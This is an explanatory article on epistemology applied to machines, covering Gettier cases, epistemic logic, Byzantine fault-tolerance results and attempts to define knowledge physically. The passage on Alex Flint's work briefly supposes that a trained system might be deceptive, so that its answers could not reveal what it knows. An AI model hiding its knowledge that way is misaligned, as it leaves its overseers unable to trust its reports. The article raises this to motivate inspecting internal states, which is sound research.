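# Formal models of what a machine knows, and how to tell reliable inference from lucky success

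## Why a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge

Formal models of machine knowledge use logic and probability to describe what an artificial agent knows or believes in a given state. The agent can be a robot, an image classifier, a language model or an ordinary program. Much of the models' vocabulary comes from epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and how people acquire it. The models also share one of epistemology's harder problems, which is that an agent can draw a sensible conclusion from good evidence and still be right only by luck.

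This problem matters in practice for machines because people judge most systems by counting correct answers, including lucky ones. If a system's lucky answers depended on conditions that held during the test, it starts to fail when those conditions no longer hold, even though the system hasn't changed. Explaining what a lucky correct answer lacks requires an account of knowledge. The usual starting point is justified true belief, which philosophers showed to be inadequate in the 1960s.

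### Belief, truth and justification

This section concerns knowing that something is so, such as that the shop is open, rather than knowing a person or knowing how to ride a bicycle. On the three-part analysis, a person knows a claim exactly when it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it.

The truth condition is the least disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) points out that although many people felt sure Hillary Clinton would win the 2016 US election, nobody knows that she won, because she lost. A claim can be true even if nobody can check it. For example, a tossed coin has landed heads or tails even if nobody looks at it.

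Belief here means outright belief, which is closer to being sure than to thinking something likely. There is some dispute over whether knowledge requires it. The philosopher Colin Radford described Albert, who thinks he is guessing on a history quiz but gets many answers right, including 1603 as the year Elizabeth I died. Radford held that Albert knows the date without believing it. His critics reply either that Albert believes it tacitly or that he does not know it. We cannot appeal to a feeling of sureness in a machine, so we use a working definition on which a machine believes a claim if it has an internal state or output by which it treats the claim as true when it answers or acts.

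The justification condition excludes lucky guesses. Someone who is convinced for no reason that a coin will land tails does not know that it will, even if they turn out to be right. Philosophers disagree about what makes a belief justified. Some say it depends on the evidence available to the believer, and others say it depends on the track record of the process that produced the belief. Both ideas also apply to machines. In the examples below, a belief is justified if the agent's evidence supports it.

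If justification had to guarantee the truth, almost nobody would know anything about the world outside their own mind, since ordinary evidence never rules out every way of being wrong. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck*, this is why most contemporary epistemologists settle for fallible justification, which makes a claim very probable without guaranteeing it. A belief based on good evidence can therefore be false, or true only by luck.

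### Three ways of being right by luck

The best-known demonstration takes up barely three pages. Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, began with two assumptions. A person can be justified in believing something false. And if a person is justified in believing one claim, and correctly deduces another from it, the person is justified in believing the second claim too. He then described two cases, of which this is one:

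1. Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted the coins in Jones's pocket. There were ten.
2. Smith therefore has strong evidence that Jones will get the job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket.
3. From this he deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket.
4. In fact Smith himself will get the job. He also happens to have ten coins in his own pocket, and does not know it.

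Smith's conclusion is true, he believes it, and his evidence supports it. But he does not know it, because the coins that make it true are in his own pocket and he counted someone else's. Anyone who wants to keep the three-part analysis must reject one of the two assumptions or insist that Smith does know. Few philosophers have found any of these options attractive.

Russell (1959), in *My Philosophical Development*, gave a simpler example. A man looks at a stopped clock, believes that it is going, and happens to look when it shows the right time. Russell used the clock against a weaker claim than Gettier's target, that true belief alone is knowledge, and he did not discuss whether the man's belief is justified. But trusting an ordinary-looking clock is reasonable, so the example also works against the three-part analysis. Of the classic cases, it is the closest to a machine, because the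 instrument is at fault and the person reading it has done nothing wrong.

In the third example, nothing is faulty. Henry is driving through the countryside and points out a barn to his son, which he sees clearly in good light. He doesn't know that the district is full of papier-mâché barn fronts that look exactly like barns from the road, but he happens to be looking at a real barn. Goldman (1976) observed in *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge* that most people would say Henry knows he sees a barn, but would take it back once they heard about the fakes. Henry's evidence is the same either way, so the three-part analysis cannot explain why they change their minds.

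The clock and the barn involve different kinds of luck. Pritchard (2010), in *Achievements, Luck and Value*, illustrates the difference with an archer. In one version, a gust of wind blows a well-aimed arrow off course and another gust blows it back. Pritchard calls this intervening luck, because something comes between the archer's skill and the hit. The stopped clock is a case of the same kind, since its hands no longer track the time and the man's belief is true only because of when he looked. In the other version, no wind blows, but every target except the one the archer picked has a hidden force field that would have repelled the arrow. Pritchard calls this environmental luck. The shot was good, as was Henry's look at the barn, but each took place where a similar attempt could easily have failed.

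Intervening luck is the less controversial threat to knowledge. Pritchard himself thinks that the archer among the force fields has a real achievement, while the archer saved by the wind does not. Philosophers disagree about Henry. Ernest Sosa accepts that Henry knows, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems* notes that some epistemologists do not count the barn as a genuine Gettier case. The disagreement affects how one would look for the fault in a machine. Opening the stopped clock would reveal the problem, but examining Henry's eyes would reveal nothing, because the problem lies in the fields around him.

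A "Gettier-like error" is a justified true belief whose truth is an accident relative to what produced it. The stopped clock is a plain example, and the barn is a disputed one. "Error" here refers to a fault in how the belief came to be true.

### The lottery ticket

Stronger evidence might not have given all these people knowledge, because even a very probable true belief can seem to fall short of it. Suppose a fair lottery has a million tickets and one winner. Someone holds a ticket and believes, before the draw, that it will lose. The belief has a probability of 0.999999, and it is true. Many people still deny that the holder knows the ticket will lose. Yet many of them would say that the holder knows it lost after reading the winning number in a newspaper, although newspapers surely misprint numbers more often than once in a million times.

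If both reactions are right, knowledge needs something that high probability does not supply. One suggestion is that the evidence must be connected to the outcome of the draw. The ticket holder's evidence is not, since the holder of the winning ticket has exactly the same evidence, whereas the printed number depends on which ticket won. The reactions are only intuitions, and someone could reject them and say that a probability of 0.999999 is enough for knowledge. Neither of Pritchard's kinds of luck obviously explains the reactions, because nothing in the lottery has broken down and there are no fakes.

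### Attempts at repair

Most philosophers who responded to Gettier tried to add a condition or to replace justification with something better. The simplest addition is that the belief must not rest on a false premise. This rules out Smith's belief, which he inferred from the false premise that Jones would get the job. It does not rule out the belief in a case by Brian Skyrms, in which a man strikes a match of a brand that has always lit when struck and believes that it will light. His match, the first defective one ever made, is too impure to light by friction, but a freak burst of radiation ignites it as he strikes it. All his evidence is true, but his prediction comes true by luck. The condition can also exclude too much, because a person with two independent lines of evidence, one sound and one mistaken, may still know.

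A causal condition requires that the fact itself cause the belief. This rules out the stopped-clock case but counts Henry's belief as knowledge, because a real barn caused it. For this reason, Goldman abandoned the causal theory he had proposed in 1967. Reliability theories require that the process behind the belief produce mostly true beliefs. Eyesight does, so at least the simple version of reliability theory also counts Henry's belief as knowledge.

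Counterfactual conditions concern what would have happened had things been somewhat different, such as whether the person would have held the belief even if it had been false (sensitivity), or whether the belief could easily have been false (safety). Goldman's answer to the barn case is also counterfactual. He suggested that to know a claim, a person must be able to tell the actual situation apart from every *relevant* situation in which the claim is false. Because the district contains fakes, the possibility that the barn is fake is relevant, and Henry cannot rule it out by looking. Goldman left open whether there is always a correct answer about which alternatives are relevant, for instance if the only fake barns were in Sweden, or if a single one had once stood there and was now gone. Engineers face much the same difficulty in deciding which faults a design must allow for.

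None of these repairs has won general acceptance, and the philosopher Linda Zagzebski offered an explanation in 1994. If the added condition does not guarantee truth, a counterexample can be constructed by starting with a false belief that is justified and meets the condition, then changing the story so that the belief is true by luck. In her example, Mary, who has good eyesight, sees her husband's brother in the living room and mistakes him for her husband, so she falsely believes that her husband is in the room. If the story is changed so that her husband is also in the room, but out of her sight, her belief is true, but she still does not know it.

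Some philosophers conclude that knowledge cannot be analyzed into simpler parts. Timothy Williamson, the best-known defender of this view, treats knowledge as basic and uses it to explain other notions, such as evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he has no very direct argument for this view; his case rests largely on how much it can explain. Williamson agrees that whoever knows something has a true, justified and safe belief, but he denies that such conditions add up to knowledge. The conditions above can still help test a machine, because a necessary condition can expose a lucky answer even if no list of conditions is complete.

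### The stuck thermometer

Zagzebski's method also works on a simple machine. A controller reads 20 °C from a thermometer that is accurate to within 2 degrees when it works, but may be stuck. The controller concludes that the room is at most 22 °C.

| Thermometer | Reading | Room | Belief that the room is at most 22 °C | Does the reading depend on the room? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 20 °C | 20 °C | True | Yes |
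| Stuck | 20 °C | 20 °C | True | No |
| Stuck | 20 °C | 30 °C | False | No |

The controller has the same evidence in every row and draws the same conclusion from it. If that evidence justifies the belief when the thermometer works, it also justifies the belief when the thermometer is stuck. In the hot room, the controller then has a justified false belief. Cooling the room to 20 °C makes the belief true, even though the thermometer is still stuck. This is a Gettier-like error of the same kind as the stopped clock.

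A tester who checks only the controller's answers will mark them correct in both 20 °C rooms. A longer test helps only if the room is sometimes above 22 °C. Suppose the tester compares 1,000 hourly conclusions, about six weeks' worth, with the real temperature during mild weather, when the room never rises above 22 °C. A controller with a thermometer stuck at 20 °C scores 100 per cent, and so does one with a working thermometer. If the room is above 22 °C for 50 of the 1,000 hours, the controller with the stuck thermometer scores 95 per cent. The tester now has a reason to suspect a fault, but the score is only the share of hours in which the room was at or below 22 °C. The other 950 answers still count as correct, although the thermometer would have given the same reading at any temperature.

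The barn case has a counterpart here too. Suppose that nine of ten identical rooms are at 30 °C and have thermometers stuck at 20 °C, while the tenth is at 20 °C and has a working thermometer. A technician installs the controller in a room chosen at random, which happens to be the tenth. Its thermometer has no fault, and the reading depends on the room's temperature. Whether the controller knows that its room is at most 22 °C is still as debatable as whether Henry knows he sees a barn.

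### The machine as knower and the user as knower

So far we have asked whether the controller has knowledge, as we would ask about Smith or Henry. Often the knowledge that matters is that of the person who relies on the machine. In Russell's example, the man who looks at the clock holds the belief, and the clock is only his instrument.

Whether a machine can know anything depends partly on how much a knower must understand about its own methods. The philosopher Fred Dretske wanted an account of knowledge on which a frog or a dog can know things. He asked what an animal with a perfectly reliable way of forming beliefs would gain from a further justification for trusting it. By that standard, a controller with a working thermometer could count as a knower if it has beliefs. If a knower must also have reasons to trust its own sensors, the controller doesn't qualify, because it has only the reading.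 Edward Craig started from the purpose of the concept of knowledge, and suggested that people use it to identify reliable informants. Someone choosing which thermometer to trust has a similar purpose, and doesn't need to decide whether thermometers have beliefs.

The two questions can have different answers. Suppose an engineer picks a controller at random from a display panel. Its thermometer has always worked, but most of the others are stuck and give the wrong temperature for their rooms. That controller may count as knowing the temperature of its own room, while the engineer, who could easily have picked another, is in Henry's position. The engineer can also be better placed than the controller. If she warmed the thermometer in her hand a minute ago and saw the reading rise, she has good reason to think it is not stuck and can rely on it with some confidence. If the controller keeps no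 record of her check, it still has only the number 20 to go on.

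## Knowledge as truth in every situation the machine cannot rule out

A controller that reads 20 °C cannot tell from the number alone whether its thermometer is working or stuck. In the standard logical model of knowledge, an agent knows a claim if the claim is true in every situation that the agent cannot distinguish from the actual one.

In 1962, the logician Jaakko Hintikka set out the idea that an agent knows something if it is true in every situation the agent considers possible. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which Alice and Bob are due to meet in a coffeehouse at noon. Ten minutes before, each knows whether they will be on time but not whether the other will. Alice will be on time, and she considers two situations possible, one where Bob is on time and one where he is late. She is on time in both,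 so she knows that she will be on time but not whether Bob will. The definition also covers knowledge about knowledge, so Bob knows that Alice knows whether she is late, because that is true in every situation he considers possible.

Logicians call these situations possible worlds. Each one is a complete way things could be, including the state of the machine and its sensors.

### From a person's information to a machine's state

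It is hard to say exactly which worlds a person's information leaves open. For a machine, a designer can answer the question by looking at what the machine has stored. Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses, Ronald Fagin and Moshe Vardi developed this into the runs-and-systems model, which they set out in their 1995 book *Reasoning About Knowledge*. It uses these terms:

- A *run* is one complete history of the system, moment by moment. The designer specifies the set of all runs that could happen.
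- A *point* is a particular moment in a particular run. Points play the role of possible worlds.
- An agent's *local state* at a point is everything the agent has stored at that moment.

Two points are indistinguishable for an agent if its local state is the same at both. Write φ for any claim, and K φ for "the agent knows φ". Then:

> K φ is true at a point exactly when φ is true at every point where the agent has the same local state.

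A machine with more memory can therefore know more. If the controller stores only the current reading, its local state is "20". If it stores a week of readings and they rose from 17 to 20 overnight, it can rule out the worlds in which the thermometer has been stuck all week, but not those in which it got stuck a minute ago.

The definition doesn't require the machine to contain a sentence that expresses φ. Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories of Knowledge in AI and Robotics*, described the then prevailing view that a machine knows a fact only if it stores a sentence expressing it or can derive one from other stored sentences. His alternative, the situated-automata approach, analyzed knowledge as a relation between the machine's state and the state of its environment over time. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986), in *The Synthesis of Digital Machines with Provable Epistemic Properties*, pointed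 out that knowledge defined this way obeys the usual logical laws even if the machine stores no formulas. The designer writes a specification in a logic of knowledge, compiles it into a digital circuit, and uses the logic to prove things about the machine. According to the survey page *Rosenschein and Kaelbling*, the resulting machine manipulates no symbols and responds within a provable time limit.

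### The S5 principles

The definition has four consequences, which together make up a logic called S5:

- **Truth.** If the agent knows φ, then φ is true. The actual point is one of the points with the agent's local state, so φ must be true there.
- **Closure under consequence.** If the agent knows φ, and knows that φ implies ψ, then it knows ψ.
- **Positive introspection.** If the agent knows φ, it knows that it knows φ.
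- **Negative introspection.** If the agent does not know φ, it knows that it does not know φ.

The introspection principles hold because what an agent knows depends only on its local state. If it knows φ at one point, it knows φ at every point it cannot distinguish from that one, and the same goes for not knowing.

We expect knowledge to be true, but closure is implausible for a real machine, because an agent that satisfies it knows everything that follows from what it knows, which philosophers call logical omniscience. Van Ditmarsch, Halpern and their co-authors explicitly assume that their agents "can do perfect reasoning". Mathematical theorems are true in every possible world, so even the thermometer controller knows all of them. Encryption would also be useless against such agents. If an eavesdropper has stored an encrypted message and the public key, its local state is compatible with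 only one original text, so it knows that text under this definition of knowledge. In practice, working out the text could take longer than anyone has.

One response is to build the limits of computation into the logic. *A computational model of belief* (Kaplan and Schubert, 2000) treats the step from what an agent has explicitly learned to what it believes as a finite computation, without specifying which one. Another response is to accept omniscience and read K φ as "the agent's state carries the information that φ". Closure is harmless on this reading, which is close to the situated-automata view. But the definition then describes what an ideal reasoner could work out from the machine's state, which may be far more than the machine can use.

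Negative introspection causes a different problem, which better reasoning doesn't solve. The man who looks at a stopped clock thinks he knows the time. He doesn't, so by negative introspection he knows that he doesn't, and he should not be fooled. An agent that has negative introspection and reasons perfectly can lack knowledge, but it cannot mistakenly think it has knowledge, so the logic needs something besides K to describe Gettier-like errors.

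### When a robot should stop

Despite these idealizations, the definition is useful for planning how a robot should move when its sensors are imperfect. The designer needs a rule for when the robot should stop. A good rule is sound, meaning the robot stops only inside its goal, and complete, meaning it is sure to stop there eventually. An obvious candidate is to stop as soon as the robot knows it is in the goal.

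*Verified Synthesis of Knowledge-Based Programs in Finite Synchronous Environments* (Gammie, 2025) uses an example from the book by Fagin and his co-authors. A robot starts at position 0 on a line, and its goal is to stop at position 2, 3 or 4. At each step, the environment either leaves the robot where it is or pushes it one place to the right. The robot has a sensor that reports its position with an error of at most one, and its only available action is to halt.

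"Halt when you know you are in the goal" is not yet something a robot can execute. To turn it into a rule about readings, the designer checks which positions are compatible with each one:

1. A reading of 2 means the robot is at 1, 2 or 3. Position 1 is outside the goal, so the robot does not know it has arrived.
2. A reading of 3 means it is at 2, 3 or 4. All of these are in the goal, so the robot knows it has arrived and halts.
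3. A reading of 4 seems to allow position 5, which is outside the goal. But to reach 5 the robot must first have been at 4, where the sensor shows at least 3, and it would have halted there. So it can only be at 3 or 4, and it halts.

The rule is therefore to halt when the sensor reads 3 or more. It is sound, and if the environment keeps pushing, the robot halts at position 4 at the latest.

The last step of the reasoning is circular. A reading of 4 gives the robot knowledge only because of what the robot would have done earlier, and what it does depends on what it knows. Gammie avoids the circularity by assuming that agents can tell the time. What the robot knows at step 10 then depends only on what could have happened in ten steps, so the designer can work forward from the start and reach essentially one program. Gammie's algorithm does this automatically, and he proved it correct with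 a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a proof.

The guarantee depends on the assumption about the sensor. Suppose the designer adds worlds in which the sensor is broken and can produce any series of readings. In one of these worlds, the robot is still at position 0 while the sensor shows 3. The robot then never knows it is in the goal, and a robot that follows the rule never halts.

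### The thermometer in three worlds

The same thing happens to the controller. The three cases in the earlier thermometer table, all with a reading of 20 °C, can serve as its possible worlds. Their names, *working/20*, *stuck/20* and *stuck/30*, give the thermometer's state and the room's temperature.

Let φ be the claim that the room is at most 22 °C. The controller's local state is "20" in all three worlds, so it knows φ only if φ is true in all three. Because φ is false in stuck/30, the controller does not know φ in any of them, including working/20, where nothing is faulty and φ is true.

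This definition excludes lucky success, since an agent that knows φ is right in every world it cannot rule out. But if the agent cannot rule out that a sensor is broken, the sensor gives it no knowledge, even while it works. The definition requires a guarantee of truth, which most philosophers stopped demanding when they accepted fallible justification.

The controller does know that if the thermometer is working, the room is at most 22 °C, because this weaker claim is true in all three worlds.

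### Why an agent that may be faulty cannot know that anything happened

Computer scientists have proved a general version of this result for distributed systems, in which several machines cooperate by exchanging messages. The hardest machines to deal with are Byzantine ones, which can go wrong in any way. They can send false messages, ignore their programs and hold records of events that never happened. *Causality and Epistemic Reasoning in Byzantine Multi-Agent Systems* (Kuznets, Prosperi and colleagues, 2019) extends the runs-and-systems model to cover them by giving every real event a fake counterpart that leaves an identical entry in the machine's local history.

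The theorem is that if even one agent may be faulty in this way, and it could be the agent in question, then that agent can never know that a particular event occurred. Nor can it know that it is itself free of faults. The proof takes any run and builds a second one that the agent cannot distinguish from it:

1. Pick a moment in the original run and take the agent's local history up to that moment.
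2. Start a new run from the same initial state. In each round, replace everything the agent witnessed or did with a fake that leaves the same entry in its history.
3. Keep all the other agents inactive. The model allows delays of any length, so this does not make them faulty.
4. At the chosen moment, the agent's local history is the same in both runs, but in the new run nothing in it really happened.

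The new run has only one faulty agent, so it is possible as long as the designer allows for at least one fault. A technical condition ensures that the run's opening can be continued into a complete run. The agent is in the same state in the new run, where the event never took place, so in the original run it does not know that the event took place. It also does not know that it is correct in the original run, because it is faulty in the new one.

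This is called the brain-in-a-vat scenario, after the philosophers' story of a brain kept alive and fed false experiences. *Communication Modalities* (Kuznets, 2024) stresses that the result applies to faulty and correct agents alike, even in a run where no agent is faulty. *The Persistence of False Memory* (Schlögl, Schmid and Kuznets, 2020) proves that the problem remains even when all the agents have perfect clocks and work in synchronized rounds, although these help agents detect some faults.

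Under the theorem, the agent still knows what its history contains, whether or not the entries are accurate. It can also sometimes find out that it is faulty, for instance if its history contains an action that its program would never have chosen. Similarly, a reading of −300 °C, which is below absolute zero, proves that the thermometer is broken, but no reading proves that it works.

The result also depends on the kind of fault. Machines lose knowledge of events when faults could have made their records false. If machines can only crash or fail to send messages, their records are still accurate, and the older model of knowledge works without changes.

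### Belief as knowledge on the assumption that all is well

This looks like a serious problem for anyone programming such a system. Moses formulated the principle that if φ is a necessary condition for an agent's action, then the agent's knowing φ is also a necessary condition. If the controller may turn off the cooling only when the room is at most 22 °C, it may do so only when it knows that the room is at most 22 °C. If it can never know this, the cooling stays on forever.

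The solution is older than the theorem. Moses and Shoham (1993), in *Belief as Defeasible Knowledge*, deliberately reversed the slogan that knowledge is justified true belief. They took knowledge as the starting point and defined belief as knowledge relative to an assumption. If the assumption is that the agent is correct, meaning free of faults, the definition is:

> B φ = K(correct → φ)

The agent believes φ if its state guarantees that φ is true, assuming the agent is working correctly. This knowledge is called defeasible because it can fail when that assumption is false. For the controller, the assumption must include that the thermometer is working correctly too.

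The definition makes B φ a kind of justified belief, because the evidence must be good enough to guarantee φ in the absence of faults. A correct agent that believes φ is always right, so it can safely act on B φ. A faulty agent can be wrong, but it might not follow its program anyway. Kuznets concludes that designers of Byzantine systems should make agents act on B φ instead of K φ. Correct agents then act as they should, and the controller can turn off the cooling.

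B also implies that every agent believes it is correct, since K(correct → correct) is trivially true. An agent that knows it is faulty believes this too, along with every other statement, because "if I am correct, then φ" is true for any φ when "I am correct" is known to be false. After a reading of −300 °C, for example, the controller believes both that the room is at most 22 °C and that it is not. A practical program therefore has to check for known faults before acting on its beliefs.

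Messages need yet another notion. Suppose the controller tells a second machine that the room is at most 22 °C. If the controller is correct, it believes what it says, and φ is true. If it is faulty, the message could mean anything. Kuznets and his co-authors therefore introduced a weaker operator that they called hope:

> H φ = correct → K(correct → φ)

Here "correct" refers to the sender. H φ is automatically true for a faulty sender and equivalent to B φ for a correct one. Kuznets argues that H φ is exactly what a receiver learns from a message φ in a Byzantine system. A single message therefore doesn't establish φ. But if at most *f* agents are faulty and *f* + 1 different agents send the same message, at least one of them is correct, so the message is true.

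The receiver could itself be faulty and might have imagined all the messages, so it gains belief rather than knowledge. In *A Sufficient Condition for Gaining Belief in Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Distributed Systems*, Schlögl and Schmid (2023) worked out conditions under which an agent can form such beliefs from its own history, and a procedure for checking them in finite time. They also found that an agent needs less confirmation once it has identified some of the faulty agents. For example, if at most two agents are faulty, the receiver needs matching messages from three agents to be safe. If it has already identified one faulty agent, matching messages from two of the others are enough.

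### A Gettier-like error in the logic

The three thermometer worlds now come apart:

| World | Is φ true? | K φ | B φ | Correct? | Correct and B φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working/20 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stuck/20 | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Stuck/30 | No | No | Yes | No | No |

B φ is true in all three worlds because the controller's state is the same in each, and φ is true in the only world where the thermometer works. In Stuck/20, as in the stopped clock example, B φ and φ are both true but "correct" is false.

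The formula is only an approximate test for this kind of luck. In the Byzantine model, an agent permanently stops counting as correct after its first fault, even if the fault has nothing to do with φ. A controller that garbled one message last month would count as faulty today, although its thermometer works perfectly and its belief about the room does not depend on luck. Avoiding such false alarms would require a definition of "correct" that covers only the parts of the machine that the belief depends on, and the logic does not identify those parts.

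The obvious repair is to say that an agent really knows φ when it is correct *and* believes φ. As the last column of the table shows, the controller then knows φ in working/20, where it knew nothing under the original definition, and its lucky belief in stuck/20 no longer counts as knowledge. Anything an agent knows in this sense is also true.

The repaired definition also avoids the problem with negative introspection. In stuck/20 the controller does not know φ, but it believes that it does, since it would know φ if its thermometer were working. The man with the stopped clock makes the same mistake. Because the controller's state is the same in working/20 and stuck/20, it cannot tell whether it has this kind of knowledge, and someone has to inspect the thermometer to find out.

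It even gives the usual verdicts on the lottery. Before the draw, the ticket might win without anything having malfunctioned, so the holder doesn't believe, in the sense of B, that it will lose. But a newspaper that prints the wrong number has malfunctioned, so if "correct" covers the newspaper, a reader of an accurate report counts as knowing that the ticket lost. These verdicts depend on whether an error would require a fault, not on how probable the error is.

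Fake-barn cases are harder. The controller in the tenth room has a working thermometer, while those in the nine identical rooms around it are stuck. The controller is correct and believes φ, so on the repaired definition it knows φ. People who think Henry knows that he sees a barn will accept this result. Those who disagree can extend "correct" to cover the surroundings, for example by requiring that the thermometers in neighboring rooms also work. The controller then no longer counts as correct.

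It is unclear how broadly to define "correct." It might cover the neighboring rooms, every room in the building, or every thermometer from the same factory. Goldman had the same difficulty deciding whether fake barns in Sweden would count. Broadening "correct" also makes belief easier, since the agent may take more for granted. At the extreme, a designer could include φ itself in what "correct" means. B φ would then be true whatever the thermometer showed, and the controller would "know" φ whenever φ was true and nothing else was wrong. This definition of knowledge is useful only if someone can say what counts as correct without first deciding which beliefs should count as knowledge.

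### Who decides which worlds are possible

Everything so far depends on the designer's list of possible worlds. If the list contains only worlds with a working thermometer, a controller that reads 20 °C knows, in the original sense, that the room is at most 22 °C. Adding stuck/30 to the list removes that knowledge, although the machine and the room have not changed. The list assigns no probabilities to its worlds, so a fault that occurs once in a million years has the same effect as one that occurs every day.

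A designer can sometimes change the situations a machine cannot rule out by changing the system. Van Ditmarsch, Fruzsa and colleagues (2024), in *A Logic for Repair and State Recovery in Byzantine Fault-tolerant Multi-agent Systems*, describe an agent that is correct but does not know it, because it cannot rule out a world in which it is faulty. They add a repair that would have made the agent correct in that other world too. After the repair, the agent knows that it is correct, even though it needed no repair in the actual world.

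In other cases, the designer makes an assumption. Suppose the controller has three thermometers, and its designer assumes that at most one can be broken and that the controller itself is reliable. If all three show 20 °C, then under these assumptions at least two are working, and the controller knows in the original sense that the room is at most 22 °C. But the thermometers share a power supply, and one day a surge leaves all three stuck at 20 °C. The designer's list of possible worlds does not include this one. Under the designer's model, the controller still knows that the room is at most 22 °C, even if the room is at 30 °C. If the room happens to be at 20 °C, the controller is right by luck, but its belief still counts as knowledge under the model.

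## When an internal state counts as belief or knowledge

Under the runs-and-systems definition, a designer ascribes knowledge to a machine from outside, by working out what its local state guarantees. This is manageable for a controller whose state is a single number, but much harder for a neural network, because its internal states come from training and nobody assigned them meanings. Researchers have therefore looked for features of a machine's internal states, or of how it uses them, that would justify saying that it believes or knows a claim.

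### Four physical definitions of knowledge

Alex Flint, an independent AI safety researcher, posed the problem in its most general form in *The accumulation of knowledge* (2021), a series of blog posts. He describes a sealed shipping container with animals, plants and computers inside, and someone who claims that knowledge is accumulating in one corner. Flint wanted a definition that would let us check this claim from the physical facts, without assuming which parts of the container are agents or computers.

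Flint explains his practical reasons in the opening post, *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (2021). Training might produce a system that knows more than its makers expect, such as a robot vacuum cleaner that has learned how the people in the house behave. If the system might be deceptive, its answers can't establish what it knows, so the test has to examine its internal state. Flint tried four definitions of knowledge and found a counterexample to each.

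On the simplest account, knowledge accumulates in a region as the region comes to resemble the world around it, as a chart comes to resemble a coastline while a sailor draws it. But the same chart saved as a computer file looks nothing like the coast. To recognize the file as a map, an observer would have to see how its contents change when the coastline is different, which they can't see from a single snapshot.

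Mutual information measures this kind of dependence. It is defined in terms of entropy, which is uncertainty measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and anything whose state is certain has an entropy of zero. The mutual information between X and Y is the sum of their separate entropies minus the entropy of the pair:

> I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y)

Suppose the room is at most 22 °C in half of all hours and hotter in the other half, and the controller stores only whether the reading is low or high. Four different thermometers would give these values, in bits:

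| Thermometer | H(room) | H(reading) | H(pair) | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right 90% of the time, in hot and cool rooms alike | 1 | 1 | 1.47 | 0.53 |
| Stuck on "low" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Always wrong | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another, not whether the first represents the second correctly. A thermometer that is always wrong scores as high as one that is always right, since anyone who knows about the fault can reverse its readings.

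Flint's second definition is that knowledge accumulates in a region when the region's mutual information with its surroundings increases. His counterexample is a rock orbiting the Earth. Light reflected from the Earth leaves subatomic traces on the rock's surface, so the rock's exact state comes to carry an enormous amount of information about human affairs. Nobody would say the rock knows about them. Carrying information may be necessary for knowledge, but the information also has to be in a form that something can use.

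To exclude such traces, Flint next counted only information in a *digital abstraction layer*. This groups a system's detailed physical states so that the current group is enough to predict the next one. In a computer's memory, many arrangements of electrons count as a 1 and many others as a 0. Someone who knows all the ones and zeros can predict the next ones and zeros without knowing where each electron is.

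A camera that stores everything it sees is a counterexample to this definition, because it would count as knowing more than a person who forgets most of what they see but builds a working model of it. Processing stored data also can't increase the data's mutual information with the outside world. If the vacuum cleaner turned months of video into a model of its owners' habits and then deleted the video, its knowledge under this definition would not increase and would probably fall, although it could now predict its owners much better.

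Flint had hoped that abstraction layers would explain how a computer can learn about itself, for example by mapping its own processor with an electron microscope. In the comments on *Knowledge is not just digital abstraction layers*, a reader pointed out that the electrons determine the ones and zeros, so the mutual information between the two is just the entropy of the ones and zeros, whatever they are about. Flint accepted the objection.

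His last definition, in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (2021), concerns what a system does. Knowledge accumulates as the system's actions become more finely tuned to one particular state of its surroundings. Flint proposed a test for this, which he called kidnapping:

1. A self-driving go-kart sees a right turn ahead through its camera and plans for it.
2. At the last moment, the tester freezes the world and swaps in a left turn.
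3. The kart handles the left turn badly, and worse than if it had been approaching a left turn all along, because it has already partly committed itself to turning right.
4. The tester repeats this with many environments. The more the swaps harm the kart's performance, the more it had learned about its surroundings.

A simpler kart drives straight until it hits a wall, then corrects its course. It handles the left turn just as clumsily with or without the swap, so it scores zero. Adding a hard drive that records all its sensor data doesn't change its score, so the test gives the right result for the recorder.

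Another counterexample is a ship whose crew draws an accurate chart of a coastline and then sinks before anyone uses it. No action depended on the chart, so on this definition the crew gained no knowledge. Flint stipulates that the ship is sailing into a storm that is certain to destroy it, so we can't defend the definition by saying that the crew might have used the chart. When one reader didn't find the example troubling, Flint replied that he would want to know if his vacuum cleaner were building a model of human psychology, even if it never acted on the model.

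In the comments on the same post, the researcher John Wentworth makes a suggestion that may help with the ship. He imagines an agent that chooses an action for every possible world but must choose the same action in worlds it cannot distinguish. For example, a medieval smith who can't tell two kinds of iron apart has to treat them alike, unless someone gives him a note that depends on which kind it is. This adds actions to the idea of indistinguishable worlds. A chart would then count as knowledge because of the choices it makes available, even if the crew drowns before making any.

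### Starting from mutual information

Another commenter thought Flint was asking too much of a single definition and should start from mutual information and build up. In the most basic sense, an object "knows about" anything it shares mutual information with. It also has know-how if it can take part successfully in some pattern, as a screw can in a threaded hole. Information is *accessible* relative to a goal if gaining it makes the object better at reaching that goal. The rock's traces are then information that is not accessible for any goal, like the tiny changes a passing event might leave in a sleeping person's cells.

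Flint liked the simplicity of this but replied that it now requires defining a goal. This is a serious problem for his project, which was meant to work for a sealed container the observer knows nothing about. It matters less for a machine with a known task. The controller is there to keep the room cool, so we can ask whether the reading helps it do that. But the answer may differ for another task, so on this approach a machine would know things only relative to a purpose.

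### Predictions as knowledge

Some researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from the results of its own actions, have proposed that all of an agent's knowledge should consist of predictions about what it will sense if it behaves in a certain way. For a robot, knowing that a wall is to its left might consist in predicting that its bump sensor will fire if it turns left and drives on. The advantage is that the robot can check such knowledge itself, without a person to label walls.

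Kearney and Pilarski (2019), in *When is a Prediction Knowledge?*, examined the usual form of these predictions, the general value function. It estimates a weighted sum of the future values of some signal C:

> G = C₁ + γC₂ + γ²C₃ + …

Here C₁ is the signal one step ahead, C₂ the signal two steps ahead, and so on. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later values count for less. A prediction is true to the extent that it matches the sum the agent later observes.

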